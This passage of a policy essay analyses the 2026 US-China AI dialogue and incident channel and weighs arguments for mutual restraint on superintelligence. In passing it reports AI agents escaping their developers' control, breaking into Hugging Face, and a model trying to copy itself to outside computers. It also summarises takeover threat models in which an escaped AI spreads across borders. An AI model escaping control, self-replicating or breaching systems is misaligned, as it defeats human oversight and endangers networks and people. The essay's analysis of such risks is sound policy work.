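On 24 September the two presidents spoke about AI at the White House. According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), this was the first time they had jointly addressed the warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Xi said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI's development "always under human control". Earlier that day Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took to mean that he still opposed new restrictions.

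The results came out after the visit. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) appeared late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own text the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both:

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
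| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Both governments confirm that they agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel. Neither text contains a promise to slow, test or refrain from anything. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), they also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. Those communications could matter just as much if one side mistook an AI's actions for an attack.

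The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" from then on. Even if Xi agreed to this, his government has not adopted the name. China's text uses "AI" throughout. Two months later, in the Chinese state news agency's record of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi still talks about AI, while Trump talks about super intelligence.

The name matters a little, because a channel reserved for incidents with superintelligence in the usual sense might receive its first call too late to be useful. The White House clearly means AI in general, but diplomats normally try to keep such ambiguities out of an agreement about emergencies.

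### What counts as an incident?

Neither government has defined an incident. It is unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The closest thing to a definition is in a proposal the United States made before the summit for a system to alert the other side to AI incidents that threaten national security, as reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

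That test works well in the easiest case, when AI agents that have escaped in one country break into the other country's power companies. Both governments gain from the call, even if they trust each other on nothing else.

Other cases are harder. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the victim was another American company, so Washington might have seen no reason to inform Beijing. But knowing the agents' methods would have helped any government protect its networks. A laboratory might also discover, before any harm was done, that a new model had tried to copy itself to outside computers. A warning of this kind would probably help the other side most, but it would also reveal what an unreleased model can do and give the rival's spies a good idea of where to look.

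Under the American proposal, a government with embarrassing news would decide for itself whether the news was serious enough to share. A better definition would list events that always require a call, such as an AI system running on machines that its developer does not control. Silence would then mean that a government either knew of no such event or was breaking the agreement. If a Chinese laboratory lost track of a model and the Chinese government failed to report it, the American government could at least point to a broken promise when it found out.

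The AI channel will also work only if both sides answer it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defense ministers, and China declined even though the telephone line was working. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither the staffing of the AI channel nor the steps that would follow an alert had been made public by 17 November. The channel is so far only a plan, though some commentators have compared it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

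### Two views of where rules should be made

Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, as writing soon afterwards that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control". Kratsios had taken the same position at the New Delhi summit in February.

On 28 September, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that China wanted to continue the dialogue but regarded the United Nations as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Guo also described the talks as part of the relationship of "strategic stability" that Xi had proposed in May.

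Each position suits the country that holds it. The United States has the leading AI companies and would be outvoted in a body where every country has an equal vote. China can expect support there from many poorer countries, which want access to AI and resent American control over chips. In 2024 each government backed the other's resolution on AI in the General Assembly, so the disagreement has grown since.

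However, Kratsios's warning doesn't rule out an agreement between the two countries alone. He objected to global rules and to a dialogue that gradually leads to them without anyone deciding that it should. If the two presidents exchanged a promise that either could withdraw, no international body would be in charge of American companies. Administration officials have given different impressions of whether the administration wants such a promise.

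Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the most positive of them. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he promised that the two countries would share methods of testing advanced models (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Models would be tested before release, and Bessent also wanted to discuss how to keep "human judgment" in command of the technology. But he warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide, and the plan contained no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). He said the countries were still establishing the channel, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

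Sharing test methods is a substantial step because governments cannot agree to stop a dangerous model until they agree on how to recognize one. Officials who have compared tests are also better prepared to write rules later. But sharing carries a risk, since the other side can learn what to build from a good test of whether a model can design a weapon or take over a network. The two governments will probably find it easiest to share tests of whether a model obeys its operators, because a country gains little military advantage from an AI that doesn't.

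### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

China's record of the meeting, published by Guangming Online as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence from Xi on AI. He said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. According to the record, Trump called for more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence". The record includes an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but no new agreement on AI.

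The two presidents also held talks with Vladimir Putin of Russia. Those talks led to agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

The American account went much further on 20 November, after Trump returned to Washington. He said at a press conference that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI, as quoted in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the LessWrong forum. Trump did not explain what the guardrails would be. In *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, Ordoñez (2026) found little in the press conference beyond a joint statement of unity on some issues.

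Trump's two positions are, strictly speaking, compatible, because he could reject global rules and still accept a few made with Xi. That would also fit what Kratsios wrote in September. But "we're going to do" describes a plan, and China's record contains nothing that a Chinese official would have to carry out.

Bessent was more definite in an interview the same day, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the trip's main achievements.

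The agreement Bessent described would go well beyond the one reached in Lima if China confirmed it, because it would cover conventional war as well as nuclear weapons. Its scope is unclear because Bessent described it in more than one way. He first spoke of "any military decisions", which would include a ship's defenses firing automatically at an incoming missile. Navies have used such systems for decades because people react too slowly, and neither country is likely to switch them off. He then spoke of "major military actions" and of launching a "major military operation". Under that version, a general would have to approve an invasion, which would presumably happen anyway, but a swarm of drones could choose its own targets once the operation had begun.

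None of this appears in China's record. Xi's sentence about human control is compatible with Bessent's account, but equally with Xi having said only what the record contains. The promise about nuclear weapons is narrower and two years older, but it remains the stronger one because both governments put it in writing.

Even a clear promise of this kind would only stop a government from deliberately handing its weapons to a machine. MIRI fears that a machine will take power that nobody gave it, most likely a machine built by a company for civilian work. A rule about who may order a military operation does not affect how that machine is trained.

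In the same interview, Bessent said that the promise had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. His government had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips in the week of the summit.

### How Trump's words changed

On September 10 a reporter asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he answered, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). He was concerned instead that China might beat the United States, which he thought was ahead by about a year.

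Three days later, in Ireland, Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen", as quoted in *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Scribner's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026) counted his post the next day as his third rejection of safety rules in three days. He also called the safety concerns a "hoax", according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026).

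By 20 November the president was talking about joint guardrails, and he had said of superintelligence that "it may be too super", which jacquesthibs used as a title. Someone who compared only the first and last of these statements would conclude that within ten weeks the president had changed his mind about the greatest danger of AI.

There are good reasons to be careful. Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so "too super" may be a joke about that name as much as a judgment about machines that surpass people. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that even early on, in Ireland, he acknowledged a need for some regulation, though he gave no specifics. On 19 November, the day before he announced joint guardrails, he was still warning that regulation would hold back innovation.

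Trump's record before 2026 also suggests that his remarks are a poor guide to his policy. In February 2024, as a candidate, he told Fox Business that AI was maybe the most dangerous thing out there, referring mainly to faked videos. Yet on his first day back in office he revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. In September 2026, his officials were negotiating an incident channel in the same month that he made his scornful remarks.

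Trump's newer remarks still have some value. A president who publicly calls a danger a hoax makes it awkward for his staff to negotiate about it. Once he has announced joint guardrails, Bessent can ask his Chinese counterparts what they should contain without seeming disloyal, and members of Congress can ask what became of them. The remarks are weak evidence of what Trump believes, but somewhat better evidence of what his officials may now discuss. A specific new restriction on what an American company may do would be stronger evidence of a change.

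Xi's language has been much more consistent. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading committee, that AI brought risks never seen before, and called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of danger and respond to emergencies. He used almost the same words about human control in Washington and in Shenzhen. That November, a Party journal went further and warned of a threat to human survival, but Xi has not said this in his meetings with Trump.

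Xi's steady calls for communication and coordination also commit him to little. He has not publicly offered to stop any kind of AI research if the Americans do the same. The public record shows only that Xi is willing to talk about limits, although Trump's loud rejection of them can make Xi appear to want them. Nobody has yet tested Xi's willingness with a specific proposal.

### The missing November meeting

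Both governments had said that the dialogue would hold its next session by or in November. On 17 November, EconoTimes still described the talks as due. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but neither China's record of that meeting nor the report of his interview afterwards mentions a session. As of 5 December, neither government appears to have announced one.

The only session that a government has clearly confirmed is the one held during the trade talks in September. Officials may have met in private, or both sides may have decided that the conversation in Shenzhen would count. A private session might be more productive, since experts can admit problems more freely when no press release will follow. But outsiders have no reason to credit the dialogue with results when none have been published.

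A delay of a few weeks means little in diplomacy, and the presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. But officials also expected a second round after the Geneva talks, and more than two years passed before the two governments announced another dialogue on AI.

### Useful channels or no limits

Analysts mostly agree on what the two presidents have achieved but differ on how much it matters. The September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts quoted by CBS News thought its working groups were important because they could keep disputes from escalating. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), several analysts expected modest steps that might lead to closer cooperation later, but thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon.

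Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI valuable for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". The analysts also disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is, which affects how they see the results. Someone who expects AI to develop slowly would see a working channel in 2026 as a sensible start, while someone who expects full recursive self-improvement in 2027 would expect the channel only to give earlier warning of a disaster.

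The pessimists are right about the lack of limits. Nothing Trump and Xi agreed has required a laboratory in either country to delay a model, run an extra test or admit an inspector. The only limit the two countries have agreed on is the nuclear promise of 2024, which binds armed forces rather than AI developers.

Optimists reasonably argue that communication channels come first, since two governments that have never exchanged a warning about AI are unlikely to begin by inspecting each other's data centers. A channel also lets each side learn whether the other tells the truth, if the other reports incidents that it can confirm from its own sources. This only works if both governments use the channel often, and for incidents minor enough that neither is afraid to admit them. If they kept it for national emergencies, they would not know until the first emergency whether they could believe each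 other.

The presidents' meeting in Miami will test how serious they are. The two governments could easily name the officials who will answer calls on the channel and publish a one-page list of incidents that require a call. Neither step would slow down any American or Chinese company. So far, AsiaOne expects the presidents to deal with tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce at the meeting.

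## The argument from self-interest, premise by premise

Trump and Xi have agreed to talk about AI, but neither has accepted a limit on developing it, and neither would trust the other's promise to keep to one. According to the argument from self-interest, they could still agree on limits. A man who hates his neighbor won't set fire to the wall between their houses, because his own house would burn too. If superintelligence is dangerous in the same way, two governments could both choose not to build it, even if they neither like nor trust each other.

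### How it differs from other reasons to hold back

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that each state puts its own survival first, and ask what such a state would do. Their argument differs from an appeal to trust, which requires a government to believe its rival's promises, and from an appeal to shared values or altruism, which requires it to put something above its own advantage. The physicist Arthur Compton made the latter kind of appeal when he discussed the fear that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. He said it was better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the end of mankind. Katzke and Futerman quote Compton but do not rely on his reasoning.

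Coercion also works through self-interest, but one government creates the danger in order to change another's behavior. For example, a country might stop building superintelligence because a rival threatened to bomb its data centers. In the argument from self-interest, the danger comes from the AI and would exist even if the rival made no threats.

Some observers blame self-interest for the lack of cooperation so far. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* describes the two powers as choosing "self-interested, techno-nationalist priorities" over working together on safety. This is compatible with the argument from self-interest, because a selfish government will race if its leaders believe the winner will dominate the world, but will stop if they believe the winner will die with everyone else.

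### Who makes the argument

In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2024) attacks a strategy proposed by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in which a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly and use it to gain military superiority. Tegmark argues that this would be a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes, rather than an ordinary arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser. He proposes that each government impose safety standards on its own companies for its own country's sake, as it already does for medicines and aircraft, without needing a treaty first. Companies could sell any "tool AI" that people can control, but anything as capable as a human at essentially all mental work would need a numerical safety guarantee, like the failure rate that regulators demand for a jet engine, which no developer can supply today. Once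 the United States and China had each adopted such rules, they would have a reason to harmonize them and pressure other countries into following.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who lead the school of thought behind MIRI, made the bleakest version of the case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue that a government which understood the threat would have no incentive to rush ahead and would want to help enforce a treaty. They also want monitoring, and military force as a last resort against a country that continues anyway. Their argument from self-interest therefore covers only governments that believe the warning, and they rely on coercion for the rest.

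Katzke and Futerman assume, as people who favor racing already do, that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and well informed. They argue that if both assumptions hold, a race is likely to end in war, loss of control, or a dangerous concentration of power inside the winning country. Their argument does not require a prior belief that AI is dangerous.

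Others have addressed the argument to politicians. In RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Jason Hausenloy urged Trump to strike a deal with China on superintelligence alone. The two countries would keep competing over ordinary AI products, and even over drone warfare. Hausenloy thinks China might agree willingly, but wants the US to hold the threat of cyberattacks on Chinese data centers in reserve. In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, proposes only a light framework of common definitions and minimum safeguards, and thinks a shared perception of threat may be enough to bring the rivals together.

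For all their differences, these writers mostly depend on the same five premises:

1. An AI that escapes control harms its builder's country as much as the rival's.
2. The chance of this is high enough to outweigh the gain from winning.
3. Leaders on both sides can come to believe both of these things.
4. Each side would rather that both held back than that both raced.
5. Each side can be sure enough that the other is holding back.

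Tegmark's argument only partly depends on the last premise. If superintelligence were certain to kill everyone, a country would have no reason to build it even if its rival did, because building a second one would protect nobody. The less certain the disaster, the more each side needs to know what the other is doing.

### An escaped AI would not stop at the border

The first premise rests largely on MIRI's point that nobody would own a superintelligence with the wrong goals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats loss of control as a "public cost", which falls on both the developer and its rival.

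*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how such a system could cross borders by spreading copies of itself over the internet, as computer viruses do. It also cites a suggestion by the researcher Lukas Gloor that the system could send its source code and engineering instructions to governments with little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world. A country that had kept its own laboratories closed might then face a neighbor that the escaped system was helping.

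This is much less convincing for smaller accidents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did no known harm to China. If an escaped system shut down American banks for a month, some people in Beijing might see an opportunity. An AI the United States had built to attack Chinese networks might also keep attacking them after its makers lost control of it.

When most of the harm falls on the builder, the builder has a good reason to be careful even without an agreement, and its rival has little reason to give anything up in return. The premise is therefore strongest for AI capable enough to evade every government, and an agreement that relies on the premise should focus on such AI. The risk of accidents with weaker systems can still give rivals some reason to agree, because nobody knows beforehand how far an escape will spread.

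### Whether the danger outweighs the prize

Greminger quotes Trump telling reporters in July 2026 that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period". Katzke and Futerman argue that a leader who values winning so highly should also be more afraid. An AI that gave its owner a decisive advantage would have to be able to defeat a nuclear-armed military and any AI the rival had by then, so if the owner lost control of it, the owner's army could not stop it either. The AI would also need to improve extremely fast, before the rival could copy it, steal it or bomb the data center. Faster improvement leaves engineers less time to work out how to control each new version.

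This argument is hard to reject for anyone who expects superintelligence to decide the contest between the two countries. It shows that the danger tends to grow with the potential gain, but not that the danger is greater. An overwhelmingly powerful AI might still turn out to be obedient. The argument also doesn't apply to a modest military advantage from weaker AI, which may be all that many generals want.

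Yudkowsky and Soares concede that if AI offered a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, some state might be reckless enough to try it. They answer that the true odds are far worse. But Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of human extinction often come out at around 5%, which is about the risk that Yudkowsky and Soares think a state might take. For a broader class of catastrophes, which includes permanent loss of control without extinction, Roussel and colleagues assume 15%. In a review titled *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) judges that the book has not settled the matter.

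An argument meant to persuade governments should therefore work at a 5% or 15% risk of extinction, not only when extinction is nearly certain. Even 5% is a large risk for a country that counts only its own people. For the United States, it means an expected 17 million deaths, more than ten times the number of Americans who have died in all their country's wars. Leaders who value winning more highly will still accept more risk.

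A leader may also accept that AI is dangerous but think that only the other side's AI is likely to escape. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in 2024. He argued that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could use part of that lead to work on safety at the critical moment, whereas a country in a close race would risk losing if it slowed down. On this view, racing is the safer policy, provided the more careful country wins.

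Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's argument assumes China would let the United States finish without attacking first, and then either accept American terms or lose its government without intolerable harm. It also assumes that Washington would make safety an important goal. Katzke and Futerman add that China would be least tempted to attack if it thought it might still win the race. But the race would then have to be close, leaving the Americans no spare time for safety. Being more careful than a rival is an advantage only if a country can stay ahead while doing so, and even a large lead might disappear overnight if spies stole the model's weights.

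### Whether leaders can come to believe it

Governments act on the danger they perceive, which may differ from the true danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising, citing public warnings by scientists, Biden's executive order on AI, the Bletchley summit and the new safety institutes. Most of this evidence dates from before Trump revoked the order and the summits turned to investment, so it is weaker than it looks. The trend has already reversed once and could reverse again.

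The incidents of 2026 are better evidence that leaders can change their minds. A president can dismiss a philosophical argument about machine goals more easily than a report that a machine broke into a company last week. Hausenloy notes that a document from a 2024 meeting of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee listed AI as a potential risk alongside biohazards and natural disasters. But Rendall and colleagues expect politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because nobody has experienced it.

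Each side may also suspect that the other is warning of danger in bad faith. The leading country may see the warnings as a trick to slow it down while its rival catches up, and the country behind may suspect a plan to keep it there permanently. Many countries have long made a similar complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep their nuclear weapons.

People who doubt the companies' warnings often call them advertising. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, responds in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). He points out that the heads of the AI companies took the danger seriously before they ran those companies. He also finds it hard to think of another industry that attracted investors by saying its product might kill everyone, when it could have just promised power and profit. This is a good answer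 to the accusation of hype, but a company might sincerely fear AI and still lobby for rules that hurt its competitors more than itself.

Talk of a race can be self-serving too. Rendall and colleagues compare the American technology industry to earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats because they gained from the competition. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which would be odd if the United States were in a race for survival.

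"Almost entirely" seems too strong. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, according to the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank cited by Roussel and colleagues. Wu does not speak for the Chinese government, but American officials' worries about Chinese ambitions have some basis.

An agreement between selfish states does not require much sincerity. If both sides accept the same limit and can check each other's compliance, a government is protected even if its rival's speeches about humanity are insincere. An offer to open one's own laboratories to inspection is also a good test of sincerity, since a government that only wanted to slow its rival would be reluctant to make it. But a rival that doesn't believe in the danger has more reason to cheat, so the two sides need more checking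 when they are less sincere.

### Whether both would rather hold back

If both countries race, each spends more, keeps more secrets and has less time to make its systems safe. Either might also attack to stop the other from finishing. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a forum post, points out that a race can leave both sides worse off in absolute terms even if one gains power over the other. Tegmark thinks countries would give up little by showing restraint, since tool AI could deliver nearly everything people currently want from AI. His claim looks more doubtful than it did in 2024, because general-purpose systems do a growing share of the research that he might have left to specialized tools.

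Opponents of a pause often object to one country pausing alone. The American Enterprise Institute, as quoted by Roussel and colleagues, warned that a pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That is a serious objection to an American pause while China carries on, but it doesn't apply to an agreement under which both countries stop.

The political scientist Joseph Grieco made a deeper objection in 1988, long before anyone applied it to AI. He argued that states care about relative gains as well as absolute ones, because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. A state may therefore refuse a deal that makes it richer if the deal makes its rival richer still. Grieco expressed this in a formula:

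U = V − k(W − V)

Here U is how much the state values an outcome, V is its own payoff, W is its partner's payoff, and k is how much it cares about the gap between the two payoffs. k is small between close allies and large between enemies.

Suppose that a race that ends safely is worth 60 to the United States and 40 to China, and that mutual restraint is worth 50 to each. If k, the weight each country puts on relative gains, is 0, mutual restraint leaves the United States 10 worse off and China 10 better off. If k is 1, the safe race is worth 60 + (60 − 40) = 80 to the United States and 40 + (40 − 60) = 20 to China, so mutual restraint leaves the United States 30 worse off and China 30 better off. Concern about relative gains makes the leading country more reluctant to agree and the trailing country more eager.

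Extinction would leave no gap between the two countries, so suppose it counts as −100 for each. With k at 0, the United States would prefer mutual restraint as soon as the chance of extinction in a race exceeded about 6%. With k at 1, the threshold would be about 17%. If extinction were ten times as bad, these thresholds would fall to about 1% and 3%. All the numbers are invented, but they illustrate how Grieco's objection affects the argument, because rivalry raises the risk a country is willing to run without removing the limit on it.

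Relative gains also affect what kind of limit each side will want. If both countries stopped where they are, the Americans would keep their lead. A ceiling somewhat above today's best models would let Chinese companies catch up. American negotiators who thought like Grieco would therefore ask for a halt and their Chinese counterparts for a ceiling, though both could honestly say that they wanted to keep AI under control.

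### Whether each can be sure of the other

Analysts quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) think the two countries have to overcome their distrust. Katzke and Futerman think moderate confidence would be enough. In their analysis, each country would race to build superintelligence only out of fear that the other was doing so. The worse a race would be compared with mutual restraint, the more doubt each can tolerate. They also expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centers, which a rival could see without permission.

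*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the usual comparison with nuclear weapons. A country that fires nuclear missiles expects missiles in return, which deters it from firing. But if a country secretly built a superintelligence and managed to control it, its victim would have no time to build one in response. The post concludes that restraint makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of doom well above 50%.

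That conclusion would follow if cheating stayed hidden until it succeeded. If one country detected the other's project a year before completion, it could restart its own or respond in other ways. The two sides therefore need early warning more than perfect inspection. Even after losing the race, a country might not be helpless. According to Rendall and colleagues, James Fearon, another political scientist, has argued that a country could protect its nuclear forces with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, winning the AI race is worth less than either side supposes, and cheating is less tempting.

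However, Fearon also identified an awkward problem for any such agreement, known as the commitment problem. In 1995 he argued that rational states sometimes fight even though both would prefer a deal, because both know that one of them will later have a reason to break it. For example, a state that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its future strength, but it cannot guarantee that it will keep the promise.

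With AI, success in safety research could give a country a reason to break its promise. Suppose both countries hold back because nobody can control a superintelligence, and then a Chinese laboratory finds out how. The danger that made China keep its promise would be gone, but the benefits of getting ahead would remain. Similarly, Roussel and colleagues expect that a country would rationally pause only until it had more to gain from getting ahead of its opponent than from further work on safety. A promise could also fail because cheating became easier. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which no satellite could identify.

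Politics can have the same effect. A president facing an election within four years may value a quick advantage more than the country's long-term interest warrants, and a successor may not share the original fear. Even a sincere government can break a promise unknowingly if it can't see what its companies are doing. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, AI agents started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, but the company made no real disclosure until the end of July. If Washington had promised Beijing that no such thing was happening, it might have been breaking its word for two months.

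Katzke and Futerman accept that no realistic pledge between states could outweigh a threat to survival. A leader who breaks a public promise risks embarrassment, but that matters much less than safety from conquest. Katzke and Futerman rely on verification instead, because a country will not cheat if it expects the other to notice and race in response. Rendall and colleagues would start with joint research on safety. Joint research is the better answer to a breakthrough in control, because two countries that learn to control superintelligence at the same time will at least not surprise each other.

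An agreement can still be worth making despite the commitment problem, but the problem limits how long self-interest alone can sustain it. Two governments could reasonably promise to hold back for a year, check each other, and renew the promise if the danger remained. A promise to hold back forever would be less believable. The hardest clause to write might be the one covering what happens when somebody claims to have solved the problem of control, because both sides will want to settle who may use the solution before they know who will find it.

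### A leader who fears defeat as much as extinction

Some politicians accept that AI could kill everyone and still want to win. Hausenloy reports that the Republican senator Ted Cruz said he would rather die and be turned into American paperclips than Chinese ones. The joke refers to a thought experiment in which an AI turns the whole world into paperclips. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials could repeat the Cold War reasoning behind "Better dead than Red" and accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

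This attitude isn't necessarily foolish. Countries have recovered from conquest, but a dictatorship with a superintelligence might never fall. A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* guessed that Amodei considers permanent authoritarian rule, if nobody acts to prevent it, far more likely than extinction. Someone with those beliefs could agree with nearly everything Tegmark says about AI and still want to race.

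Katzke and Futerman give a numerical example of such a leader. The United States is about to build superintelligence, and its president sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, the president sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which the president considers just as bad as extinction. The president will go ahead because 10% is less than 20%. An agreement would have to cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10% to change that decision. More generally, the chance that the agreement fails must be lower than the chance that the leader's own engineers lose control. A president who saw only a 1% chance of losing control would want an agreement that was 99% certain to hold.

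The answer changes if victory is uncertain. Suppose the Americans have only a 60% chance of winning, and still a 10% chance of losing control if they win. The race then has a 46% chance of ending badly for them, 40% from a Chinese victory and 6% from their own accident. An agreement with a 20% chance of failing would be far better. Even someone who worried only about a Chinese victory, as Cruz claimed to, should prefer a 20% chance of it to a 40% chance.

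So a leader with this fear has most to gain from an agreement when the race is close, and least when victory seems near. This weakens the case for an agreement in 2026, because Trump thinks the United States is about a year ahead. Xi, whose companies are behind, should find the argument more persuasive. The best reply to an American who is confident of winning is probably that a lead of months could disappear through theft, sabotage or one good idea in a Chinese laboratory.

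*Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post, treats the same fear as a reason to demand that a rival stop. If China were building something that might kill everyone and, if it didn't, would almost certainly bring permanent Communist Party rule, the obvious response would be to demand that China stop and prove it had stopped. China could make the same argument about an American project. The post supports backing the demand with force if negotiations fail. Fear of defeat can therefore lead to either an agreement or a war over a data center.

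### When people cause the harm on purpose

The argument is about machines that nobody controls, but governments also fear misuse. Greminger sees signs that the United States and China are exploring ways to keep the most powerful models away from malign actors. Whether the two countries' interests coincide here depends on who those actors are.

Rival governments' interests coincide well when the danger is a terrorist who uses AI to design a disease. A pathogen released in Chicago could reach Shanghai within days, so the American and Chinese governments each gain from safeguards in the other country's models. Rivals have less of a shared interest in stopping criminal hackers, who can choose their victims. Western governments have long accused Russia of tolerating gangs that attack only foreigners, and any country could do the same with gangs that use AI.

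The shared interest largely disappears when a government uses AI to attack a rival. A state that uses AI against its rival's power grid intends the harm, and the harm falls on the other country. Katzke and Futerman therefore suggest separate agreements for autonomous drones, automated cyberwarfare and systems that can design biological weapons. They think a single treaty on all AI would be infeasible, because armies and civilians will use much the same general-purpose systems. Such a treaty would also require each government to give up weapons it wants in order to prevent an accident it fears.

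Even where both sides want the same protection, they may disagree about who should give up more to get it. A rule against publishing the weights of powerful models would make it harder for terrorists to remove the safeguards. But it would hurt Chinese companies much more than the leading American ones, which mostly keep their weights secret. China could agree that the danger is real and still ask for something in return.

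An autonomous cyberweapon poses both kinds of danger. While it remains under control, it harms only its target, and its owner has no selfish reason to give it up. If it escapes and keeps spreading, it may infect computers in the owner's own hospitals. Two governments that intend to keep spying on and hacking each other could therefore still agree not to release a weapon that neither could recall.

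## What those in power in Washington and Beijing stand to gain or lose

The president or party leader who signs an agreement depends on supporters, officials and companies who want different things from AI. The argument from self-interest leaves this out because it treats each country as a single actor. A limit on AI could protect a country and still lose its leader so much support that he would never accept it.

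### Country, ruler and company

A country's interest here means the safety and prosperity of its people over decades. A ruler also wants to stay in power, keep allies loyal and be remembered well. A company wants revenue, investors and a lead over its competitors. A thriving AI industry serves all three, so the cases where their interests differ are easy to overlook.

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to China and that the American government would take a quarter of the revenue. The decision gave Nvidia more customers and Trump income for the Treasury. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* quotes Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, calling the decision "nuts". It argues that without a clear path to superintelligence, strict controls might achieve little and would shut American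 suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. That argument is weaker now because it relied on a plateau in AI progress that did not last. If superintelligence is close, each chip sold to China harms the United States more, but Nvidia earns the same from it.

In China the Party's interest prevailed over a company's in November 2020. Regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares two days before what would have been the largest such sale in history. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticized them in public. The decision hurt Ant's investors and frightened other entrepreneurs, which was probably bad for the economy, but it made clear that the Party was in charge.

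A leader's personal interests can also favor an agreement. Hausenloy's article in RealClearWire appealed to Trump's hopes of a Nobel Peace Prize and his liking for direct deals between leaders. Trump cannot run for president again, so his place in history may matter more to him than the next election. But signing an agreement would bring him much the same praise whether or not it restrained anyone.

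### Two negotiations at once

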